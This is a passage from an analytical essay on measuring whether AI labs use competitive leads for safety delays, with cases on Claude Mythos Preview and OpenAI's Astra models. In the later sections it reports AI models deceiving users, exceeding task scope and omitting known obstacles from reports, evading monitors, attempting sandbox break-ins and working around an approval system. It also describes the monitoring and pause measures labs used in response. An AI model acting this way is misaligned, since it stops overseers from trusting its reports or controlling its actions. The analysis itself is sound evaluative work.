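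Ordinary variation could easily produce the hypothetical result. If a lab's gaps vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 25 days, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of about 35 days. The change would then differ from what was expected by 45 days or more, in either direction, about one time in five, even with no lead involved.

### Watching what happens when a rival launches

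*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts, without data, that labs often cut short planned safety evaluations to respond to a competitor's breakthrough. An analyst could test this by checking whether labs release models unusually soon after a rival's launch, and whether they spend less time testing those models. If a lab releases a model three weeks ahead of schedule because of a rival's surprise launch, those three weeks were at least optional.

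A lab will often release a model soon after a rival's launch by coincidence. At the pace measured in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a lab's seven rivals together make about 18 to 33 advances a year. If each advance were a launch on a random day, a lab that ignored its rivals would still release between 29% and 47% of its models within a week after one of their launches. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, but probably not in reaction to it, because Altman had told staff a month earlier to expect the model within a few weeks.

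A quick release after a rival's launch is also hard to interpret. The lab may have skipped tests, or it may have finished them weeks earlier and held the model back for commercial reasons, in which case the release was responsible. Only the lab's test schedule would show which happened. Launch plans also leak, so a lab may speed up before its rival's official launch date, and an analyst who measures from that date will miss the reaction.

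### Plans that changed

When a lab moves a planned release date, the original date is the closest thing to a direct record of when the lab would otherwise have released the model. In 2025, OpenAI publicly announced two delays to its first open-weight language model in years, for different reasons. Altman put off the planned June release because the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). In July he announced the second delay. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that the company had planned to launch the following week but needed time for additional safety tests.

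OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 18 to 22 days after the week it had planned. Counting from the end of June would give at least 36 days, but would wrongly include the first postponement. The stated reason for the second postponement, the need for more safety tests, is plausible because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but not one that people have downloaded. OpenAI's Aidan Clark made this point at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Still, the reason came from the company, and a model that needs more safety tests may also need other work.

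Like a log of planned dates, this count leaves out any safety work that OpenAI had scheduled from the start. Counting changed plans therefore measures how a lab reacts to bad news more than how cautious it is overall. A cancelled release, like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, has no end date, so an analyst can report only how long the delay has lasted so far.

None of this shows that OpenAI spent a lead at the frontier, since it already sold stronger closed models. But the case does show that a single dated plan can help outsiders work out how much of a delay was due to safety. Without Altman's announcement, they would have known only of a June target and an August release, and would have had to guess.

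### How economists measured rushing in biology

Researchers have measured how competition affects careful work in at least one field. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. It uses data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, on 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had solved before.

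For most projects, the archive records when the scientists collected their X-ray data and when they deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein treated the time between these dates as the time the work had to mature. The archive also includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, which measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein. To estimate how promising a project looked at the start, Hill and Stein predicted its citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They could also see when two teams worked on the same protein at the same time.

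Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to involve a race than projects at the 10th. Scientists finished these more promising projects more than two months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary scientists with structural-genomics groups, which work on similar proteins but care less about publishing first. These groups are publicly funded and try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences to measure how much more speed rose and quality fell with a project's promise among ordinary scientists than among these groups. They estimated that competition made promising projects more than four months faster and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this a lower bound, partly because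 the structural-genomics groups may feel some competition too.

Average times alone would have been misleading. The structural-genomics groups were under less pressure than the ordinary scientists, yet they averaged 0.6 years per structure and the ordinary scientists averaged 1.7. Hill and Stein attribute this partly to the groups rarely writing papers about their structures. A lab with short release gaps may similarly have less to do before a launch, so two labs' average gaps are weak evidence of which one is more careful.

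Most of what made the study possible has no equivalent for AI labs:

| What Hill and Stein had | Nearest equivalent for AI labs |
|---|---|
| Thousands of similar projects | A few releases per lab each year, of very different kinds |
| Start and end dates for most projects | Release dates, and occasionally the end of training |
| An objective score for the quality of the work | No agreed score for how carefully a lab prepared a model |
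| A prediction of each project's promise | Perhaps pretraining loss, where labs publish it |
| Signs that another team was working on the same protein | Rivals' releases, and leaks about unreleased models |
| Scientists who did similar work without racing | No such lab at the frontier |

The missing comparison group is probably the hardest to replace. Better disclosure could supply dates, but it can't create a frontier lab that doesn't care about being first. The relation between promise and difficulty also complicates the measurement more for AI. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size of each protein, their main estimate of the drop in quality shrank by only about 10%. With AI, the models worth the most to a lab also tend to be the most dangerous. Competition pushes the lab to release them sooner while the danger pushes it to test them for longer, and a release gap shows only the net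 result.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey that could be adapted to AI labs fairly easily. They randomly varied how much competition scientists would face on a hypothetical project, and those who expected strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Researchers could ask staff at AI labs how long they would test a model, telling some that the nearest rival is a month behind and others that it is six months behind. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, but random assignment would separate the effect of the lead from everything else that differs between models.

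### Bounds when no comparison works

For most models, an analyst will have no usable comparison and can only give a range, as with undisclosed testing windows. The upper bound is the release gap minus any days when something other than safety clearly prevented a launch. The lower bound is the number of days for which safety is the only plausible explanation.

Suppose an outsider knows three things about the lab in the invented example. Its release gap ran from 1 March to 1 May, or 61 days. The servers for the launch did not arrive until 11 March. And in early April, the lab told customers that it had moved the launch from 11 April to 1 May because a safeguard had failed a test. The safety delay is then between 20 and 51 days, a range that includes the true figure of 41. If the outsider also knows that the lead was 122 days, the lab spent between 16% and 42% of it on safety. If the outsider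 knows only that the lead was between 90 and 150 days, the range widens to between 13% and 57%.

New evidence can change either bound. If the lab also ran short of servers until 20 April, it could not have kept to its plan, and the lower bound falls to 11 days. If the outsider has no evidence about why the lab waited, the lower bound is zero. Sometimes there is no upper bound, as with GPT-5.5, because outsiders don't know how early its pretraining ended.

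*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between a defender and an attacker to analyze release decisions, including the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. It calculates when giving defenders early access is better than a public release, and how long the head start should last. This helps in judging whether a lab waited long enough. It can't supply the counterfactual release date, because it calculates the best decision rather than what the lab would have done without safety concerns.

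### Setting the criteria before the release

A range of 20 to 51 days is wide enough for readers to pick the figure that fits their prejudice, so those who trust the lab will remember the 51 and those who don't will remember the 20. People would probably see the same two-month gap as caution at Anthropic and as a sign of a troubled project at xAI.

With three possible start dates and four ways to measure a lead, an analyst can calculate 12 different shares for the same model. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly making the lab look careful, and the errors were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them did. The errors are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but an analyst who tries all 12 and reports the most striking one will often be wrong.

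Scientists limit this problem by publishing their hypotheses before they see the data. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players choose Safe more often, and that players' general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers reported both failures and labelled their findings about race position as exploratory, so readers know those findings need a new test. Without the advance predictions, they could have presented the effect of falling behind as what they had set out to show.

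An analyst who wants to judge a lab's next model could publish a short, dated document before the release that states:

- which dates will start and end the release gap, and what happens if the lab doesn't publish them;
- which rival and which measure will determine the lead;
- what evidence will count as showing that safety caused a delay, and what will count against it;
- which results will lead to which verdict.

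For example, the analyst might decide that a lab spent a substantial part of its lead if the lower bound is above 25%, that it did not if the upper bound is below 10%, and that the case is otherwise undecided. The invented lab, at 16% to 42%, would be undecided. That is disappointing, but the verdict would be the same whether the analyst admired or disliked the lab. It also helps to have a second person remove the lab's name from the evidence before anyone assigns causes, although this won't work for a famous model.

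Labs can read the criteria too, and might adjust their announcements to do well on them. Events can also make a rule obsolete. Few people writing criteria in early 2026 would have included a category for the White House asking OpenAI to limit a release. When something like that happens, the analyst can add a rule, note when and why they added it, and give the verdict both with and without it.

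## What do the measures say about Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra models?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a leading model because it was good at hacking. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April but did not offer it to the public. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August and released it in September as GPT-6 Astra. Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found the model too deceptive.

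For each model, an analyst can establish the dates, work out how much of the wait was due to safety, and find when a rival caught up. Anyone who sets the criteria now already knows what happened, so a verdict deserves trust only if it holds under several sets of assumptions.

### The dates for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview confirms two of the dates. Staff got wide access to an early version on 24 February, and Anthropic released the model on 7 April to organisations that maintain important software. The company saw early in training that the model would probably be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

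Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, according to Epoch's data. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms the month and describes the June release as a safer version of Mythos.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the alignment review | First wide internal use, 24 February | 1 |
| First wide internal use | Limited release, 7 April | 42 |
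| Limited release | General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 63 |
| First wide internal use | General release of Fable 5 | 105 |

Anthropic probably needed most of the 42 days anyway. The February version was early, and most of the tests in the system card used the final snapshot. By 7 April the company had a finished model with safeguards, a system card and its first outside users, so 7 April is the most reasonable date to treat the model as ready. If Fable 5 is the right endpoint, the safety delay is then at most 63 days.

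### The reason Anthropic gave

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because that skill can be used both to repair software and to break into it, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The company did not cite biological weapons as a reason for limiting access, because it thought the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

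Anthropic says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That makes the decision better evidence that the company was willing to wait, since it could have released the model without breaking its own policy. It also means no written rule determined how long the wait should last or what would end it.

The timing also counts in Anthropic's favor. Two weeks before the limited release, the press reported Altman's memo promising a very strong OpenAI model within weeks. Anthropic therefore had reason to think a rival was close, but it still held its model back. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the limited release.

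### Is Fable 5 a fair endpoint?

If Fable 5 is essentially Mythos Preview with better safeguards, the public waited 63 days for it. Axios' description supports this reading. But Anthropic wrote in April that it would study Mythos Preview while it developed "the next generation of general-access models" and their safeguards. If Fable 5 came out of substantial new training, some of the 63 days were spent on ordinary model development. Mythos Preview would then never have had a general release, and its delay would have reached 242 days by 5 December.

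The length of the wait may also differ by skill. When Fable 5 launched in June, an Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. If Fable 5's safeguards block most of the hacking that Mythos Preview could do, then the wait for a strong general model ended in June but continued for hacking, as it should in a careful release. June is the better endpoint for measuring the commercial race, because most customers want help with ordinary work.

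### Could cost or capacity explain the wait?

A large new model can be too expensive to sell widely, and a company without enough servers for it has good reason to start with a few partners. By June, cost and server capacity were evidently not a problem for Fable 5. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same price OpenAI later charged for GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5 may have been the cheaper model that Anthropic was waiting for.

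Two pieces of evidence count against capacity as the main explanation. First, Anthropic's terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. A server shortage would explain limits on the number of partners or how much they used the model, but hardly a rule about what they used it for. Second, Anthropic had enough computing power for its own staff to use the model heavily. That was partly a choice about who should get scarce servers, so it does not rule out a shortage for customers.

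It is less clear what Anthropic did with the time. The April documents describe safeguards for general release as work still to do, and by June the company considered them good enough. Meanwhile, the partners were supposed to be finding and fixing flaws in their software, which would make the public safer even if Anthropic's engineers made no progress. To attribute all 63 days to safety, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic finished each safeguard and have evidence that Fable 5 was otherwise ready.

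### When did rivals match it?

The lead looks short on the general capability index. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, OpenAI had matched it 16 days after its limited release.

In hacking, the lead was probably much longer. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it opened to the public on 9 July, one level below its top category for cyber risk. Astra was the first OpenAI model in the top category. OpenAI says that in tests Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, which resembles Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. The two companies used different tests, so GPT-5.6 may have been closer to Mythos Preview than its rating suggests. The White House was worried enough about GPT-5.6 to ask for a limited release.

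The next table shows what share of its lead Anthropic spent, for each of three dates on which OpenAI may have caught up. The last row adds an invented server shortage that would have prevented a general release until 7 May.

| Mythos Preview ready on | Safety delay | Matched 23 April | Matched 9 July | Matched 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 105 days | More than all | 78% | 55% |
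| 7 April | 63 days | More than all | 68% | 42% |
| 7 May | 33 days | No lead left | 52% | 28% |

Anthropic delayed the release because of hacking, so its lead in hacking seems the right one to divide by when judging whether it used its lead for safety. The result is 42% if OpenAI first matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability with Astra, and 68% if it did so with GPT-5.6. The general lead is more relevant to how much the wait cost Anthropic in sales. By that measure, Anthropic held its model back for weeks after a rival of similar strength was on the market.

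### Anthropic waited one day before using the model itself

Anthropic reports a much shorter safety delay for its own use of the model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the limited release, describes Mythos Preview as widely deployed across research and development, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not fully reliably. The only delay before wide internal use that Anthropic attributes to safety was the 24-hour review. One day is between 0.5% and 2% of the lead, depending on when OpenAI caught up.

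Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the model sped up the company's research. If it made research 20% faster, staff would have gained 21 days of progress over 105 days. Subtracting those days from the safety delay would be wrong, since staff would still have used the model after a public release. But a public release would also have given the model to engineers at rival labs. By holding it back, Anthropic gave up sales and kept a research tool that its competitors did not have.

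The company concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold its policy then used, which was compressing two years of AI progress into one, but the company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Safety was also a reason for a longer internal wait. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It judged the errors minor for a model of this ability, but thought the processes fell below the standard that stronger models would need. Some problems came to light only after staff had started using the model. A day is very little time to find such problems, and Anthropic seems to have come to agree, since the wait it announced in November is 14 times as long.

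Critics have also noticed that Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day wide use of Mythos Preview began among its staff, along with a risk report whose most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. They ask whether Mythos Preview belonged in that report. The policy leaves that to Anthropic's judgment, and the company may not have known that day how much extra risk the model posed. The coincidence proves nothing, but the public did not learn how capable the model was until six weeks after staff began using it.

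### How OpenAI slowed Astra

OpenAI began slowing down before anyone outside the company had heard of Astra's hacking ability. After a security incident in July, the company stopped some of its research computing and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that this included some of Astra's training.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyber risk level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

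| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some training for two weeks after a security incident |
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical, and paused some internal work on it |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
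| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause that had already ended and a continuing hold on the largest run and many smaller workloads. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that day that the company "is pausing" some model work. A reader could easily mistake 18 August for the start of the two-week pause, which would give the wrong dates and put its end only two days before the launch.

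The large run was also for future versions of Astra. Holding it until 28 August may have delayed GPT-6 Astra's successors but probably not GPT-6 Astra itself, so an analyst should record the hold separately.

GPT-6 Astra's release date depends on which release is counted. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An interval measured to general release would be longer by those days.

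### How long was the safety delay for GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks, but it did not say when it would otherwise have released the model. The release came 27 days after the warning, and all 27 would count as safety delay if Astra was ready on 7 August. If the two-week training pause came before then and also held up the model, the total is 41 days. If only the pause held up the release, the delay was 14 days. If Astra needed ordinary work until September anyway, the delay was zero, though OpenAI's statement that it had delayed the release would then be misleading.

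The longer figures imply a very fast release schedule. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 77 days after releasing GPT-5.5. Even with the delay, GPT-6 Astra followed only 56 days later. A launch on 7 August would have come 29 days after GPT-5.6, when OpenAI's evaluations of Astra's hacking were only a few days old. The interval between launches is weak evidence, but it makes a delay of two or three weeks more likely than one of six.

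OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic about whether to slow down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level until it had worked out further protections. OpenAI wrote that rule in 2023 and followed it in 2026, even though doing so was expensive. This is good evidence that a written commitment can make a lab pause. The rule may soon change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

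### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI moved high-risk work into more isolated computing environments and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This cost will continue after the launch, and a count of days does not include it.

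These measures slowed OpenAI's own research, whereas Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview slowed Anthropic's research for only a day. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so capabilities work waited longer. But some of this work fixed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which did not cover all training and internal use with tools before the July incident. Time spent closing a gap after an incident counts as safety delay, but it is weaker evidence of caution than the same work done beforehand.

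OpenAI also reports large improvements in Astra's behavior. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave each model very hard tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding system instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

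But these figures compare Astra with an older model. To judge what the delay achieved, an analyst would need to compare Astra on 7 August with Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to changes in pretraining data, so some of it must predate the delay. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

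The new monitoring is the clearest result of the delay, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that it breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Was OpenAI ahead?

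OpenAI seems to have been catching up in hacking, since Anthropic had a model with apparently similar abilities by April. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That is true only if slowing development is different from withholding a release, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview over the same danger four months earlier. OpenAI therefore had no lead in hacking to spend, and delaying a model may have been harder while it was behind.

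OpenAI and Anthropic were level in general capability in early August, and Astra would put OpenAI ahead. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that, at its release, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the benchmarks compared. The size of this lead is uncertain because OpenAI chose the comparisons and Flash is Google's smaller line.

Later figures give a rough idea of how long the lead lasted. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Fable 5.2 was therefore only 0.3 points below GPT-6 Astra, essentially matching it. Fable 5.2's score leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, so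 the true gap could be somewhat different.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2's sister model, is dated 9 November. If Anthropic caught up that day, the shares are as follows.

| GPT-6 Astra otherwise ready on | Safety delay | Lead | Share of the lead spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 41 days | 108 days | 38% |
| 7 August | 27 days | 94 days | 29% |
| 20 August | 14 days | 81 days | 17% |
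| 3 September | 0 days | 67 days | 0% |

If Fable 5.1 was already as good as GPT-6 Astra for most purposes, OpenAI had no measurable lead, and the days of delay are the only meaningful measure.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: delay or cancellation?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and news reports disagreed about what that meant. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay, while Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) and Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) said the company would not release the model.

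The accounts disagree despite drawing on the same evidence. AP and Ray both quote Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Both also credit The Wall Street Journal with the news, but AP says the Journal reported a delay, while Ray says it reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The URL of the Journal's article, which Kobie links to, contains the word "cancel".

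OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in place of the version it had held back. An analyst who tracks versions should therefore record a cancellation, while one who tracks the product should record a delay, because customers did get a new Astra.

The Journal's report, as Ray relays it, gives a planned release month for GPT-6.1 Astra, October, whereas no planned date is available for GPT-6 Astra. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days for GPT-6.1 Astra's replacement, depending on which day in October the cancelled version would have come out. By 5 December, the cancelled version itself was between 35 and 65 days late, and the delay was still growing.

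The share of its lead that OpenAI spent is harder to estimate, because GPT-6.1 Astra has no public scores. If Fable 5.2 matched GPT-6.1 Astra on 9 November, the lead lasted between 9 and 39 days. OpenAI's wait would then be eight days longer than the lead, whichever October date is right, so the company would have spent all of its lead. If GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly better than Fable 5.2, the lead was longer and OpenAI spent a smaller share of it.

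Jain's explanation makes safety a credible reason. The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kobie, citing press reports, adds that it did not tell people about things it had or had not done. According to AP, it had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers generally want. Jain described a trade-off between staying within a task's scope and avoiding "laziness" when the model meets an obstacle.

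But a model that misreports its work is also a worse product, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might well hold it back too. The delay, though real, is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI will wait when the danger is to people who are not its customers. Mythos Preview is a better test of whether a lab will wait in that case, because a very capable hacking tool would have pleased many customers.

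A shortage of staff or servers is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI released other models in the same family, including GPT-6.1 Terra, while it held Astra back. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, came out on 26 October.

A better alternative explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra had little commercial value left. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra for testing on 26 October, four weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI may have known in September that a better and cheaper model would soon be ready, which would have made GPT-6.1 Astra much easier to skip. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and it did better on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the total cost.

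### What changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-6.1 Astra's replacement is more honest, as it should be if OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for deception. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which sounds like a milder form of the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release.

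These comparisons use GPT-6 Astra as the baseline. A comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra would be more useful because it would show whether OpenAI solved the problem in the extra weeks or accepted some of it.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the weaknesses plainly, but he reads the scores more pessimistically than the company does. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and is better at evading monitoring in some of them. He argues that if a model recognises tests more often and only matches the earlier scores, the company is doing worse on safety. That seems right, though nobody can say how much of the good behavior in tests depends on that recognition. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it has one more recognised danger than GPT-6 Astra had.

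The best-dated safety work on any Astra model comes from outside OpenAI. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives this timetable:

| Date | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 22 |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings | 18 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 |
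| 17 November | Public release | 0 |

SecureBio found that an early version of OpenAI's model, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused to help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with full production safeguards had always refused these requests, so the fault was in a second layer of protection and probably would not have reached users. Still, the outside testing served its purpose, because it led OpenAI to change the model before launch. It is unclear whether this delayed the launch, since OpenAI may always have planned to launch on 17 November.

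OpenAI was still changing the model late in the process. Some early testers complained of unproductive loops and unfinished tasks. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Ordinary product work therefore overlapped with the safety work, and would probably have taken up some of those weeks anyway.

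### The September pause has no published length

OpenAI paused training of its latest models three days before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, called this the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI did not set a date for resuming. It would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again.

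SecureBio had a checkpoint of GPT-6.2 Astra 31 days after the pause began, so if the pause interrupted training that this model needed, that training stopped for less than 31 days. The pause may not have interrupted that training at all, and other runs could have been on hold for much longer. This pause may have used up more of OpenAI's lead than the cancellation did, but an outsider can't measure how much.

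OpenAI says it also paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after the model learned to work around the blind spots of an approval system. The company rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. Such a pause directly affects the company's own research, so its start and end dates would be among the most valuable OpenAI could publish.

### Who looked more careful in August, and who was

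In mid-August OpenAI appeared to be the more cautious of the two companies. On Friday 14 August Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The following Tuesday OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, which Axios called "a bit of a script flip".

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks, making it the second leading lab to do so, according to Nolan. If "several" means at least three, the pause had begun by about 12 August, two days before Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two statements may concern different models, since the pause covered unreleased ones. But on 18 August, anyone comparing the labs by their announcements would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused anything, which was probably false.

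Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered OpenAI's pause a good sign. She argued that pacing means taking however long is needed to meet a reasonable safety standard. On this view, the share of its lead that a lab spends is the wrong measure, because a lab that needs ten days and takes ten has done enough, even if its lead was a hundred days. But outsiders can't see whether a pause was long enough, and OpenAI decided that for itself with GPT-6 Astra.

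Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but he said it was also pausing to keep more of its researchers from leaving. Several senior safety staff had already left. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and a serious incident just before a sale would be expensive. A delay meant to keep staff or reassure investors is still a safety delay if those people are worried about safety, but these motives suggest that the company might wait less once the pressure from them eases. Freedman expected the length of future pauses to depend on the market and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a lab.

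### Which verdicts survive

One way to test a verdict is to work out how much an assumption would have to change to reverse it. Under the earlier example's thresholds, a share of at least 25% counts as substantial and one below 10% does not.

The longest plausible lead for the public release of Mythos Preview ends with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. With that lead, the share spent on safety stays above 25% unless something other than safety would have prevented a general release until at least 12 May. If OpenAI instead caught up on 9 July, when it released GPT-5.6, the other cause would have to last until the end of May. A seven-week server shortage is possible, and Fable 5 may have needed new training until late May. But either one would have to account for most of the wait, and neither would explain why Anthropic limited its partners to security work.

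Small changes in the assumed launch date reverse the verdict on GPT-6 Astra. The share reaches 25% only if OpenAI would otherwise have launched by 11 August, and it falls below 10% if the company would have launched on 27 August or later. No public information rules out either date.

| Verdict | Still holds if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic spent a substantial part of its lead by withholding Mythos Preview from the public | OpenAI caught up on any of the three dates, or Anthropic lacked servers until early May | Ordinary work or a shortage of servers explains most of the 63 days |
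| Anthropic spent almost none of its lead by delaying its own use of the model | OpenAI caught up on any of the three dates | Anthropic restricted earlier internal use for much longer than a day |
| OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for safety | The delay was two weeks or four | The company's own statement is wrong |
| OpenAI spent a substantial part of its lead on GPT-6 Astra | It would have launched by 11 August and led until November | It would have launched later, or Fable 5.1 was already as good |
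| OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety | Reporters call it a delay or a cancellation | GPT-6.2 Astra was going to replace it anyway |

The second verdict is the most secure, because it depends on dates that Anthropic published and that don't make it look good. Unreleased models could change the others. Anthropic may have had something better than Fable 5.1 in August, and OpenAI may have had a match for Mythos Preview well before it released one. In either case, the true lead would be shorter than the public record suggests, and the same number of days would be a larger share of it.
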